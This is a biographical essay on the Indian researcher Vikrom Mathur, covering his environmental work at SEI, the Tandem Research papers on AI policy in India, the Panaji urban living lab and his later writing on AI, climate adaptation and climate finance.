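# Vikrom Mathur: career and work on technology and society in India

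## Education and environmental research, to 2012

Vikrom Mathur is an Indian researcher who studies how societies deal with climate change and new technology. He trained as an engineer and planner, earned a doctorate at Oxford, and worked from 1997 to 2012 for the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), an international non-profit research institute on environment and development. He later co-founded Tandem Research, a research collective in Goa, and since 2021 he has directed another Goa collective, Transitions Research. He is still an affiliated researcher of SEI's Asia centre in Bangkok, according to the institute's profile of him, *Vikrom Mathur*.

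### Engineering, planning and Oxford

Mathur has a bachelor's degree in chemical and environmental engineering from McGill University in Canada, according to SEI and his profile at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large New Delhi think tank where he has also been a fellow. His entry in The Org, an online staff directory, lists the degree as chemical engineering only.

Mathur took his master's degree at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, but sources disagree about the subject. SEI lists it as urban and regional planning, ORF as regional planning, and The Org as environmental engineering and sustainable infrastructure. Planners learn how a city or region decides where people will live, build and travel, usually among groups who want different things, while infrastructure engineers learn to design pipes, roads and treatment plants. The subject therefore bears on whether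 Mathur turned from designing things to studying decisions in Sweden or only later, at Oxford.

Planning seems more likely to be correct. The two institutes' profiles are worded so alike, down to the same unusual word order in the name of his Oxford institute, that both probably draw on one biography, most likely his own. They therefore count as a single source, though a good one. None of the three profiles gives a date for either degree.

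ORF dates Mathur's Oxford doctorate to 2011. ORF and SEI both place him at an "Institute for Science, Society and Innovation". A 2014 document from the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), another Indian think tank, uses the usual word order, "Institute for Science, Innovation and Society".

Researchers in that field treat science and technology as things that people and institutions do. They ask who pays for research, who trusts the results, how an invention or a finding becomes policy, and who bears the risk if it goes wrong. For example, an engineer designing a flood embankment works out how high it must be to hold back a flood of a given size. A social researcher asks how officials chose that size, whether the fishing families on the unprotected side had any say, and why the ministry believed one hydrologist's model over another's. To answer those questions, the researcher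 has to interview people, read files and sit in on meetings.

According to The Org, Mathur's thesis was on adaptation to climate change, meaning how people and governments adjust to the effects of warming. His profiles do not include the thesis's title, the question he asked, the places he studied or what he found.

Mathur's doctorate may well have led to his later work on artificial intelligence, but this is an inference. The Oxford institute's field covers technology as well as climate, and Mathur has since combined the two in an essay on AI and climate adaptation, found in the *Author Archives* of CASTAC's blog on the anthropology of science, technology and computing. He opens the essay by asking what knowledge should guide vulnerable communities as they adapt. He wrote it as director of Transitions Research, a decade or more after Oxford.

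### Fifteen years at SEI

Mathur earned his doctorate during his time at SEI, which says he worked there until 2012. It is not clear whether he studied part-time or took leave. The Org, the only source for his posts at the institute, lists research associate, research fellow and manager of the SEI Asia office, without separate dates. Research associate is usually the junior title, so it presumably came first. He probably managed the office at some point after January 2004, when SEI's Bangkok centre opened, according to the institute's Asia strategy for 2017 to 2019. He was attached to the centre by 2007, when SEI described him as one of its Asia staff.

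SEI is a foundation under Swedish law, now with offices in seven countries, that brings research on environment and development to policymakers. According to its annual report for 2007 (SEI, 2018), its first director, Gordon Goodman, helped set up an advisory group on greenhouse gases in the 1980s. That group later evolved into the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Bert Bolin, the Stockholm meteorologist who co-founded SEI, was the panel's first chairman.

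SEI's technical work includes building software for planning energy and water systems. By the middle of Mathur's time there, the institute was also putting considerable weight on the social side of environmental problems. The SEI report describes a case in South Africa, where the institute's researchers worked with local communities on how HIV, water extraction by mines and a changing climate combined. A rainfall model alone would not show that a dry year does more harm to a household that has already lost a wage earner to illness.

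The Asia centre did similar work closer to where Mathur was based. Its main programme in 2007 was the Sustainable Mekong Research Network, or Sumernet, which brought together universities, research institutes and campaigning groups from the Mekong region, home to more than 250 million people in six countries. The Swedish aid agency Sida funded the network. That year Sumernet published a monograph on the Mekong Delta, ran a workshop in Bangkok on how scientists can communicate with policymakers, and gave young researchers grants of $5,000 to $10,000.

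SEI names no individual staff in its account of Sumernet, so there is no basis for crediting Mathur with any of it. If he was managing the office by then, he was probably close to the work, but nothing more can be inferred from the dates.

### "High Risk Regions" and the vulnerability chapter

SEI's catalogue lists one paper with Mathur as sole author, *High Risk Regions* (2004). The entry gives Asia as the locality but has no abstract, so it is unclear which risks the paper covers or what he argued.

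In October 2007 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published the fourth *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-4), an assessment of the world's atmosphere, land, water and biodiversity and how they had changed since 1987. Nine SEI researchers contributed to it over three years. SEI names two of them, Mathur and his Stockholm colleague Frank Thomalla, as lead authors of chapter 7, which examines whom environmental change harms and why it harms some people much more than others.

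Jäger, Kok and colleagues (2007), in *Vulnerability of Human-Environment Systems*, treat vulnerability as a combination of exposure to a risk, sensitivity to it, and the ability or inability to cope or adapt. For example, a storm might hit two villages on the same stretch of coast, exposing both equally. The first village draws its drinking water from shallow wells, which the sea ruins, while the second has water piped from inland, so the first is more sensitive. If families in the first village also have no savings and no relatives in the city to take them in, they are less able to cope, and the storm may destroy their livelihoods while disrupting the second village for only a week. Building a sea wall reduces exposure. A water pipe or a savings scheme also reduces vulnerability, though most people wouldn't call either one environmental policy.

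UNEP's third *Outlook*, published in 2002, had already defined vulnerability as the meeting point between physical threats and people's capacity to cope with them, according to *Vulnerability of people and the environment* (Kok, Jäger and colleagues, 2009), a background report to the chapter. The GEO-4 group widened the analysis to include globalisation, fairness and the quality of government, reasoning that environmental change is only one of many things that make people vulnerable.

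This left them with a problem of scale. A vulnerability study usually concerns one place and its particulars, and nobody can write a global assessment by stacking up thousands of them. The group's solution was what they called archetypes. They looked across many local cases for the properties that kept recurring, and described each recurring pattern of environmental change and human well-being once, in general form. An official in a dry farming district could then recognise the district in the dryland pattern and see which policies might be worth trying. Kok and colleagues report that the group worked out eleven such patterns in some detail and had room in GEO-4 for seven:

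- common pool resources, such as a fishery that no one owns
- contaminated sites
- drylands
- energy production and consumption
- small island developing states
- technological fixes for water problems
- the growth of cities in coastal zones

The group asked how each pattern affects five parts of a person's well-being: material assets, health, security, social relations, and freedom and choice. They also traced harm across borders and generations, which they called exported vulnerability. For example, wealthy countries move the extraction and processing of raw materials abroad, leaving developing countries with the hazardous waste. The policy openings that Jäger and colleagues identify are mostly outside environment ministries. They include better access to natural resources, fairer planning, trade and aid, education, appropriate technology, and the use of shared environmental problems to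 get hostile parties to cooperate.

The method's obvious weakness, which Kok and colleagues raise themselves, is that a pattern drawn at global scale may not represent local conditions well enough to guide effective local policy. They insist that any intervention must fit its local context very closely. That is surely right, but it leaves local planners with much of the work that the archetypes were supposed to save them. The archetypes seem most useful for identifying which questions to ask in a place, and less useful for answering them.

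Mathur's share of this work was probably small, and the record does not show which part was his. Many people can share the title of "lead author" in a UN assessment. One SEI catalogue entry gives the full author list and places him thirteenth of sixteen. The other, for Jäger, Kok and colleagues (2007), *Vulnerability of people and the environment*, is for the same chapter under the title UNEP used. It lists him fourth, straight after Thomalla, with "et al." in place of the remaining names, though SEI may have moved its own people forward. The background report also suggests a small role, as Kok and colleagues list a writing team of six, including Thomalla, and put Mathur in the larger group who supplied "inputs".

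The chapter is good evidence of the problems Mathur was working on in the mid-2000s and the people he worked with, but not of his personal views. The lists of contributors don't show whether he contributed to the pattern on technological fixes for water problems, which is the closest to his later subject.

### Choosing when facts and values are both uncertain

In its profile of Mathur, SEI describes the theme of his research as the role of human choice and societal decision-making in the face of "normative and scientific uncertainty", applied to climate change, emerging technologies and human settlements.

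Scientific uncertainty concerns questions such as how far the sea will rise at a given port by 2060. Normative uncertainty is about what people ought to do or what they owe one another. For example, a city may have to decide whether to protect the port or the fishing settlement next to it if it can't afford both, and whether today's taxpayers or their grandchildren should bear the cost. Better measurements reduce scientific uncertainty but do little to resolve normative uncertainty, so a government that confuses the two can keep commissioning studies without getting any closer to a decision.

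In 2007 SEI published a proposal, which Mathur did not co-write, for dividing the cost of an emergency climate programme among countries. Sivan Kartha of SEI, with Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou of the group EcoEquity, called it Greenhouse Development Rights and based each country's share on its responsibility for climate change and its capacity to pay. According to the SEI report, the United States would bear a third of the cost, the European Union a quarter, China less than one fifteenth and India less than one three-hundredth.

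The calculation is simple if one accepts that people still struggling out of poverty should not have to spend their limited resources on averting climate change. Someone who accepted the same measurements but preferred to divide the cost by current emissions, counting rich and poor alike, could assign India a much larger share.

The theme fits what is known of Mathur's training and early work: the planning degree, the Oxford institute, a doctorate on adaptation, and a chapter on who is harmed and why. But the profile also lists him as director of Transitions Research, so SEI wrote or updated it in 2021 or later, and it describes his current research. That he worked on the same theme during his SEI years is an inference, which is safer for climate change than for emerging technologies because the record before 2012 contains very little about the latter.

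## Founding Tandem Research and studying AI in India, 2014 to 2021

Mathur became a senior fellow at ORF in November 2014, according to The Org. His profiles list no post for the two years between leaving SEI and joining ORF. ORF's profile lists him at its Centre for New Economic Diplomacy, where he curates research, mentors other researchers and studies India's development partnerships with African and neighbouring countries. The profile is undated, so some of this work may be from after 2021.

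The clearest link between ORF and Mathur's work on technology is *The Future of Work in India* (2018), in which Chapman, Saran and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements but do not list him among the five authors. ORF and the World Economic Forum surveyed 774 companies and more than 5,000 young people for the project (Kedia and Chapman, *5 ways tech can transform the future of work in India*, 2018). Such thanks can cover anything from suggesting a contact to reading the whole draft, so the report is not evidence of Mathur's own views.

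### Tandem Research and its founders

By the time that report came out, Mathur was running Tandem Research with Urvashi Aneja. Aneja was also a fellow at Chatham House, a London policy institute, which describes Tandem as an interdisciplinary collective producing "policy insights at the interface of technology, society, and sustainability".

Aneja trained in political science and, like Mathur, has an Oxford doctorate. In her profile on Authory, a portfolio site for writers, she says she studies the social effects of data-driven decision-making, including who does and doesn't gain from new technology. She taught international relations at O.P. Jindal Global University. The World Economic Forum lists her as a visiting fellow at ORF and a founding director of Tandem, so she and Mathur may have met through ORF.

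Sources differ on when Mathur and Aneja started at Tandem. The Org lists Mathur there from April 2016, while Aneja dates her time there from 2017. Tofler, a website that republishes Indian company records, lists a Goatandem Research Foundation, incorporated on 21 March 2017, with a Vikrom Dayal Mathur as director from the same day. The name suggests that this was Tandem's legal body, but the record does not confirm it. If it was, the two founders may have worked together for about a year before registering it.

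Neither founder's profile gives a reason for starting Tandem. Chatham House says Aneja led Tandem's work on AI and the future of work, so Mathur may have been less involved in the day-to-day AI research.

### The Goa lab of July 2018

Tandem convened a Technology Foresight Group of outside experts, who met in workshops called policy labs. The group's first lab on AI took place on 24 and 25 July 2018 in Aldona, Goa, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *AI for All* (2018) page. It was the first of six that Tandem planned with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German social democratic political foundation. The series was to cover health, education, agriculture and the environment.

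Tandem's staff wrote a paper from the July discussions and published it in December 2018. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) reissued it the following August. *AI for All* (FES, 2019) lists the group's 19 members, including a computer scientist from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, a Microsoft manager, a public health researcher, the founder of a job-search website, a scholar of law and poverty, and Arnab Kumar, who led work on AI at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The group included campaigners who work with poor communities but no one listed as a farmer, a factory worker or a welfare claimant, which is a gap because the paper ends with a call for public deliberation.

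The reissue lists Aneja, Mathur and Abishek Reddy K, a research fellow at Tandem, as its authors. It describes Mathur as an anthropologist of science and technology. A note says that participants disagreed and that the paper should not be read as a consensus, so Kumar's membership doesn't mean he accepted its criticism of NITI Aayog. As a named author, Mathur can fairly share credit for the general argument, though nothing shows which passages he wrote.

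### NITI Aayog's case for AI

The paper is largely a response to NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in 2018 after the finance minister asked for a national AI programme in that year's budget speech. The *National Strategy*, which Kumar co-wrote, argued that companies had so far adopted AI mainly for commercial reasons and would neglect uses that benefited society at large. For example, a company that builds a tool to warn smallholders about pests can charge them very little for it, even if the whole district gets a better harvest. The *National Strategy* called for the government to lead in five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport.

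They also saw an economic opportunity. Indian AI start-ups raised $87 million in 2017, compared with more than $28 billion in China, but a latecomer can adapt what others have invented. A tool that worked in Indian clinics with too few specialists might also be useful in other developing countries. NITI Aayog called India a potential "garage" for such tools and proposed a national marketplace where organisations could trade data, data-labelling services and finished AI models.

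The strategy's chapter on ethics and privacy acknowledges that existing data can contain bias. It adds that human judges and officials are biased too, and that an algorithm might do better. The strategy leaves out costs and detailed plans to allow wider consultation first.

Tandem at first welcomed the strategy, calling it "a good start" in the notice for the July lab and agreeing that the market alone would not produce enough AI for social needs. In the harsher paper that followed, Aneja, Mathur and Reddy K still approved of putting social goals first, but thought that NITI Aayog exaggerated what AI could do and played down the dangers. They singled out the data marketplace and the garage as worrying. The Centre for Internet and Society, another Indian group, made almost the opposite complaint in its *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, criticising the strategy for leaving out subjects such as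 defence and technology for disabled people.

### Socio-technical systems and wicked problems

The Tandem paper's argument relies mostly on two ideas from earlier social research. One is the socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and rules that produce and use it. A program might read chest X-rays as accurately as a specialist, but whether it saves lives in a district hospital also depends on the machine having power, a doctor being there to treat what it finds, and patients being able to afford the treatment. A pilot that measures only the program's accuracy won't reveal any of this. The paper criticises NITI Aayog's pilot projects for this reason, calling them "untested technical fixes" for policy failures.

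The other is the wicked problem. Drawing on the policy scholar Brian Head, the paper describes it as one with tangled causes, uncertain consequences and disputed values, where each solution creates new difficulties. Its best example is welfare. Local officials and go-betweens who control access to benefits often exploit the people who depend on them. An automated system could remove these intermediaries, but it would lose what they know about their neighbours' circumstances.

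Calling AI a wicked problem is a good warning against quick fixes, but the term is very broad. Farm subsidies and drug laws also fit the definition, and a minister who accepts that AI does too still doesn't know which project to stop. The idea is close to the theme SEI gives for Mathur's research, which is how societies choose when both facts and values are in doubt. He may have brought the idea to the paper, but the resemblance doesn't prove that he did.

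The authors were writing about AI as it stood in 2018. They thought general AI, a system able to handle a wide range of tasks, was far off, and mainly discussed programs that find patterns for one purpose, such as filtering spam. That distinction is now outdated, since a single AI model can write software, translate and hold a conversation. Their concerns about data and power depend little on that distinction.

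### The ten conundrums

The body of the paper sets out ten "social conundrums". Seven of them are, in brief:

- **Competing stories about AI.** Once officials and companies present AI as a way to help the poor, its critics appear to be standing in the way of development.
- **Concentration of power.** A few global companies hold most of the world's digital data. Making them store Indian data in India might only create Indian monopolies.
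- **Digital identity.** A fixed digital record can make it harder for people from oppressed groups to leave a caste label behind. Some people have already lost welfare because they lacked an authenticated number in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.
- **Concentration of knowledge.** When the seed company Monsanto merged with Bayer, the combined firm could pair soil data with seed data, sell farmers its own seeds and advise them on how to grow them. Farmers could come to depend on it and lose their own methods.
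- **Surveillance.** A 2008 law already made it an offence to refuse the state certain information, and AI gives officials a reason to collect far more.
- **Accountability.** It is unclear whether the designer, the user or the government should answer for harm. Companies prefer to talk about ethics, which no court can enforce.
- **Human agency.** AI may shape what people want as well as what they do, and investors choose which tasks to automate. Cleaning sewers and latrines by hand had killed more than 200 people in India in the previous year, yet few people were investing in machines to do it.

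The last of these is one of the paper's strongest points because it relies on deaths that had already happened, not on a forecast. The lack of investment suggests that investors were choosing which problems to fund based on who could pay for solutions.

The other three concern work, bias and privacy. They are a better test of the authors' reasoning because each can be checked against a competing argument or a figure.

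### Labelling data for a living

A program that recognises cows in photographs usually learns from thousands of pictures in which a person has marked the cows. NITI Aayog saw this labelling, or data annotation, as a new source of employment. It takes little expertise, and Indian workers could do it for foreign clients at lower cost. The strategy suggested tax holidays to encourage such jobs, which might employ many people who had lost their work to automation.

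Aneja, Mathur and Reddy K also expected data-labelling jobs to appear, but disliked the prospect. They thought India could go from being the world's back office to being its "back-end data annotator". They expected machine learning to threaten the call-centre and shop jobs that many young people in casual work hope to move up to. In their view, labelling would not replace those jobs as a way to advance, because it often pays badly, offers poor conditions and has no connection to the finished product.

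Labelling may well be a worse job than call centre work. But Kedia and Chapman put informal employment at 92% of the Indian total, and someone who leaves casual labour on a building site to label images indoors may be better off. The Tandem paper gives no wages for Indian labellers, so it can't show whether labelling leaves them better off. NITI Aayog's evidence is also thin. Its model was Samasource, a company that trains poor people in several countries for digital work. Samasource had hired nearly 8,000 people in about ten years, a tiny number beside India's workforce.

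The jobs survey in which Chapman and colleagues thanked Mathur also casts some doubt on the paper's gloomy forecast. It found that 33% of companies had needed extra workers because of new machinery in the previous five years, while 19% had cut staff. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because the survey covered many kinds of machinery in four industries, and only 14% of the companies used big data. It also could not count jobs at firms that had already closed.

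Aneja (2019) made a better argument in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, two months after the Tandem paper came out. She wrote that even where technology creates jobs, the workers who lost the old ones are unlikely to get them, because a middle-aged worker with few skills can't easily retrain in time. A company survey that only counts total staff would not show this.

### Learning from prison records

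The paper's discussion of bias begins with people missing from data sets, such as the many Indian women who are not online, and ends with the makeup of India's prison population. It cites a 2014 report that Muslims, Dalits (castes that others once treated as untouchable) and members of tribal communities made up 53% of prisoners. It also cites official data for 2016 showing that in some states the Muslim share of prisoners was almost three times the Muslim share of the population. The paper does not give the three groups' combined share of the population, which was about 39% in the 2011 census. They were therefore over-represented in prison by roughly a third.

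The paper raises a concern about programs that learn from such records. Some communities still live with an old label as born criminals, and police may watch them more closely because of it. Closer watching leads to more arrests for the same behaviour, and so to more records. A program that learns from those records would then rate members of these communities as likely offenders, including people who have never broken the law. If police used the ratings to decide where to patrol, they would make still more arrests in these communities, which would make the ratings seem accurate.

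NITI Aayog's reasonable reply is that the police officer may be just as prejudiced as the program. Replacing a biased officer with a slightly less biased program would be an improvement. But one officer's prejudice affects one station, while a program can repeat the same error across a whole state, and people may find the program harder to challenge because it looks objective. Neither document compares the program's errors for each group with those of the officers it replaced, which would be a fair test.

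The prison figures make the danger plausible, but they don't show that any Indian police program had caused this harm. Prisoner numbers also reflect things besides police prejudice, such as who can afford bail. Aneja's 2019 article gives a more direct example of bad data, from medicine. When an Indian hospital group began using IBM's Watson to help diagnose and treat cancer, doctors saw a strong risk of misdiagnosis because the system had learned from data on American patients.

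### "Digitally-excluded but data-included"

The paper's most original point is that a large part of India's population is "digitally-excluded but data-included", meaning that they don't use digital services but their lives are changed by decisions others make with data. In 2018 India had one of the world's largest online populations but also one of the lowest shares of people online. The paper cites a 2017 figure that 88% of rural women had no digital connection.

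A state government could use satellite images, electricity bills and phone records to estimate how poor a village is, and then cut its food subsidy. A woman there who has never owned a phone would be affected by an estimate based partly on her neighbours' phone records. Nobody would need her consent. She couldn't look up the estimate or complain about it online, and she might not know it exists.

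This undermines the usual approach to privacy. The draft data protection law of 2018 relied on consent, which assumes that people know what they are agreeing to. The paper doubted that even connected users could give meaningful consent when nobody could predict how an AI system would combine their data, and people who aren't connected have no chance to consent at all. Treating data as property that people can sell, which the paper says companies prefer, wouldn't help unconnected people much either, since their neighbours' data could still decide their subsidies.

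India passed a data protection law in 2023, and many more people are now online. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Aneja, Chamuah and Reddy K, 2020) puts the number of internet users at 65 million in 2014 and 580 million in 2019, so the 88% figure is out of date. The problem would remain even if everyone had a phone, because owning one doesn't give people any say over how officials use data about their village.

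### From diagnosis to red lines

The Tandem paper is much stronger on diagnosis than on remedies. It recommends that policymakers consider social and technical questions together, plan for the long term, fund more social research on AI, work across ministries and involve the public early. These are sensible habits, but the paper names no agency to take charge and sets no order of priority. As a social research group, Tandem also has a stake in the call for more social research, though that doesn't make the call wrong.

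The section on accountability is more concrete. It mentions audits of data, outside review of algorithms and an independent body that would approve AI systems before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Most of these are other people's suggestions. India has moved some way towards the last one in medicine. Rules from 2017, with a 2020 amendment, count software intended for medical use as a medical device, according to the Takshashila Institution's *AI Governance Healthcare*.

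The paper was also too hard on NITI Aayog over privacy. The strategy lists seven privacy measures, from a data protection law to lessons in schools, yet the paper complained that officials mentioned social concerns such as privacy and then often brushed them "under the carpet". The complaint is fairer on bias, where NITI Aayog offers little beyond finding biases case by case and funding more research.

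Tandem's next work on AI dealt more with harms that had already happened. On 2 and 3 April 2019 it held a lab in Bangalore on AI and democracy with FES and Microsoft Research, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Policy Lab on Artificial Intelligence & Democracy*. IT for Change's *Policy lab on AI & Democracy* records that participants discussed how algorithms affect political participation and access to welfare. Aneja and colleagues list Mathur as one of 31 members, but he was not an author of the paper that came out of the lab in May 2020. They report that Tandem and FES had held all six labs by then.

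Aneja and colleagues describe how an attempt to remove duplicate names from voter rolls deleted around three million voters because a matching program and a link to Aadhaar both failed. They also describe welfare officials who know a claimant personally but can't approve a payment when the fingerprint reader rejects her. This illustrates the concern in the 2018 paper about losing local knowledge. They add that official data often leaves out informal settlements, so some poor people are missing from the records used to decide where services go. Others are listed in records they have never seen.

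Tandem was also more willing to say what the government should do. In IT for Change's 2020 interview *AI and Associated Tech Developments Hold Threats But Also Opportunities*, Tandem called for "red lines" around uses such as automated facial recognition, and for new limits on the global data market. The answers appear under Tandem's name alone, so they can't be credited to Mathur. Aneja set up a new group, Digital Futures Lab, in 2021, the year Mathur left Tandem.

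## Transitions Research and present posts, since 2021

In July 2021, Mathur left Tandem and became founding director of Transitions Research, according to The Org, the only source for either date. Aneja, whose time at Tandem also ended in 2021, still runs Digital Futures Lab, where she works on the ethics and governance of AI in the global south, according to *Urvashi Aneja*, her speaker biography for the 2026 re:publica conference in Berlin.

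Neither founder's profile explains why they parted or what happened to Tandem. In 2023 the climate website weADAPT posted one of Tandem's papers with a note referring to "erstwhile Tandem Research", which could mean that the group had closed or changed its name.

### The new collective

Transitions is a non-profit with 11 to 50 staff, according to Populer's online directory entry, *Transitions Research*. Its headquarters are in Aldona, where Tandem held its first lab on AI. The collective says it studies "radical transitions that will shape India's long-term future", and how technology, society and sustainability interact in them.

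Researchers usually use "transition" to mean a change in a whole system. For example, when people switch from petrol to electric scooters, they need charging points as well as batteries, some mechanics lose their trade, and the government collects less fuel tax. Tandem also described its field as technology, society and sustainability, so Transitions Research differs mainly in taking a longer view.

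These aims are broad enough to fit almost any project, so people and projects are better evidence of what Transitions carried over from Tandem. Transitions replaced Tandem in an urban project in Panaji, and a co-author of Tandem's 2020 paper on AI and democracy later wrote about AI with Mathur and a Transitions colleague. Shantha Venugopal, a research associate at Transitions, has worked for Mathur on privacy, climate justice and data justice, according to IDR's *Shantha Venugopal*. Data justice means fairness in how governments and companies collect and use people's data. Transitions therefore continued some work on digital technology, mostly in connection with climate policy, but none of it matches the scale of Tandem's six labs.

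### Climate change in Agra

Mathur's work on Indian cities also began at Tandem. For *Human Face of Climate Change* (2019), Mathur, Mogha and Sanchez studied poor neighbourhoods in Agra, Delhi and Panaji. In Agra they interviewed people in informal settlements, which house about 56% of the city's population. One was Noor Mohammad, a rickshaw driver who had left the bank of the Yamuna because the water was making his hair fall out. Another was Sanjay, who carves miniature Taj Mahals for 14 hours a day. When the local well dried up, he and his workmates had to fetch water from a tap a kilometre away.

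The authors found it hard to separate the effects of climate change from the other difficulties in these people's lives. They concluded that people with a steady income adapt more easily, so a good climate policy would also address jobs, drainage and schooling. This is close to the idea of vulnerability in the UNEP chapter Mathur had worked on twelve years earlier, but this study includes named people.

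The Agra chapter also presents companies and apps more favourably than Tandem's AI paper did the previous year. After a private firm took over the city's electricity in 2009, even the smallest households in one settlement got meters, and power cuts became less common. Noor Mohammad earned slightly more after he registered with apps on his smartphone.

Its advice on housing is less clear. Mathur and colleagues say that people on the riverbed often have to move, but that officials who move them tend to cut them off from their work. They don't say how to choose between moving people and letting them stay. Noor Mohammad was much happier after he moved, with cleaner water but a longer journey to work. However, he chose to move, unlike a family facing a clearance order.

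### The Panaji living lab

An urban living lab tests ideas in a working neighbourhood, with the people who live there, before the city pays for a full version. For example, planners might mark out a cycle lane with cones for a month, find that it blocks the fish sellers' morning deliveries, and move it to the next street before building the permanent lane.

The lab in Panaji (Panjim), Goa's capital, began with an agreement that the Danish embassy and the city's smart-city company signed on 16 January 2019, according to *Global Urban Solutions for Sustainable Smart Cities in an Indian Context* (2021) by The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a Delhi research institute. Denmark paid for the project, and the consultancy Oxford Policy Management carried it out with TERI and Tandem, with advice from the engineering firm Ramboll. When the partners launched the lab's website on 12 November 2021,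 TERI (2021) listed Transitions in place of Tandem, and Mathur presented the work.

Oxford Policy Management's *Addressing India's urban planning challenges* dates the project from December 2019 to December 2021, so most of it took place during the pandemic. Ramboll said it had spent less time in Goa than planned because of Covid.

TERI's *Urban Living Lab for Sustainable and Smart Cities in India* (2020) lists four subjects that the team chose with the city's company: transport, flooding, the care of water bodies, and the use of data in planning. By the launch there were three, and "water resilience" apparently covered both flooding and water bodies.

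The lab's cycling work is the best documented. Padmanabhan (2021), in *Can urban living labs address India's urban planning challenges?*, reports that the lab held workshops to work out a cycle route and asked residents what made cycling difficult. By October 2021, the lab was planning how to expand the scheme. Oxford Policy Management also mentions pilots in flood management, safety audits of public spaces, and nature-based solutions, a term that covers measures such as restoring mangroves to protect a coast.

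The partners describe their work in much more detail than its results. They don't say how many more people cycled, whether any street flooded less, or which trials the city kept. Oxford Policy Management lists "outcomes" that are closer to aims, such as bringing different groups together. The most tangible product is TERI's catalogue of 100 urban projects for Indian cities to draw on. It includes Seoul's open data site and a scheme in which residents of Kibera, in Nairobi, mapped their own settlement.

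The case for such a lab is still reasonable. Padmanabhan, a consultant at Oxford Policy Management, argues that national programmes give Indian cities standard templates, favour engineering over other remedies, and leave several departments with overlapping powers. A small trial can show that a template doesn't fit before the city has spent its budget on it. She leaves open where a lab should sit, but seems to prefer an independent one, since a lab inside government could become another isolated department. But an independent lab with foreign money and no powers of its own depends on the city to continue its trials after the money runs out.

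SEI, TERI and Oxford Policy Management all call this India's first urban living lab. Two of them were partners in it, and SEI's profile of Mathur probably relies on his own account, so the claim has no independent support. It may well have been the first Indian project to use the term. Another with an urban living lab, the International Climate Initiative's *Transformative Climate Action using Participatory data driven decision making platforms (T-CAP)*, ran later, from July 2022 to June 2025. But Indian cities had presumably tested ideas on their streets before without using the term.

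SEI's profile still says Mathur is "now setting up" the lab, so its text probably dates from the second half of 2021.

### AI and local knowledge

Mathur's main signed piece on AI since leaving Tandem is *AI, Climate Adaptation, and Epistemic Injustice*, published by CASTAC in 2023. He wrote it with Hema Vaishnavi Ale, an anthropologist at Transitions, and Angelina Chamuah, an independent researcher who had co-written Tandem's 2020 paper. It is unclear which passages he wrote.

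The essay responds to official enthusiasm for AI. The technology arm of the UN climate convention had just begun a five-year plan that included AI for vulnerable communities, and India's earth sciences ministry planned to use AI in weather forecasting. The three authors worried about whose knowledge such systems would use. They took the term "epistemic injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defines it as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower".

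Fricker distinguishes two forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice, as when an official ignores a fisherwoman's warning about a creek because she is poor. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

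The paper gives three reasons why AI could make both worse. One is that AI systems for climate work learn from large sets of satellite images and weather records, which contain hardly any local knowledge. This is the most convincing of the three, although technology has changed the problem since 2023. Today's models can take in speech and text, so a fisherwoman's account of the creek could be included. But someone still has to ask her for it, and then decide whether to trust it when it conflicts with the satellite data.

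Their second reason is that few people can understand or challenge how a complex model reaches its results. They call this a hermeneutical injustice built into AI, which seems overstated. A farmer whose insurer refuses her claim because of a model's estimate knows what has happened to her. She lacks an explanation and a way to appeal, and a law could require both without changing anyone's concepts.

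The last is scale, because developers like tools they can copy from place to place, while communities adapt in different ways and disagree about what resilience means. The essay's example is ViEWS, a Swedish system that forecasts the likelihood of violence in African countries up to 36 months ahead. The fear is that people who depend on its forecasts will get less support in judging risks for themselves. The essay also cites research on Indian farming which argues that data-driven advice, combined with contract farming and insurance, can cause farmers to lose skills and fall into debt.

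None of these cases shows an AI system overriding a community's knowledge about its climate and causing harm. The clearest harm in the essay occurred in Rio de Janeiro, where projects to map and manage risk led disproportionately to favelas being cleared, but the essay doesn't mention any AI in those projects. They do support the broader point that officials can use technical authority against poor people.

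The argument is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. An accurate cyclone warning can save people even if the forecasters never consulted them. But deciding where those people should live afterwards depends on what they value and how they earn a living. The essay groups early warning with the other uses and doesn't make this distinction.

As a remedy, the essay recommends involving communities in decisions and looking at their lives with what the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called a "patient eye of love". It doesn't say what to do when residents and a model disagree. Climate change makes that question harder because past experience can become a poor guide. In Agra, a 23-year-old whom Mathur and colleagues interviewed had seen the river rise only once, when it stopped just short of the houses. In 1978 it had flooded nearly the whole old city, up to three metres deep. A warning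 based on a flood model without local knowledge might still have been correct, even though he had never seen such a flood.

The suspicion of copying is also in some tension with the Panaji lab. At its launch Mathur said that small trials could help Indian cities refine solutions for "wider deployment", and his partners hoped to spread the results to other cities. The two positions are compatible if other cities adopt the practice of testing things locally, which is partly what Oxford Policy Management had in mind, but they are harder to reconcile if cities pick finished projects from a catalogue of 100.

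### ORF and climate finance

Besides his SEI affiliation, Mathur is still a fellow at ORF, though sources give him different titles. ORF's profile lists him as a visiting fellow, while SEI and The Org list him as a senior fellow. In December 2024, ORF used both titles on one web page, with "senior fellow" in a note under a report he had co-written and "visiting fellow" in an author box that repeats his profile. The note is probably more reliable, since someone seems to have written it for that report. It is also the latest dated evidence for the post.

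Since 2021 his writing for ORF has included energy and climate policy. On 8 March 2024, International Women's Day, ORF's Hindi site published an article by him whose title describes empowered women as vital to India's clean energy transition.

The December 2024 report, *COP29* (Mathur and Roy, 2024), covers the UN climate summit held in Azerbaijan the month before. Mathur and Aparna Roy, who leads ORF's work on climate and energy, judged that the summit had failed on its main subject, money. Governments had set a new target of $300 billion a year for developing countries, up from $100 billion. Mathur and Roy compared this with the $1.3 trillion a year that those countries need, a figure they give for 2030 in one place and 2035 in another.

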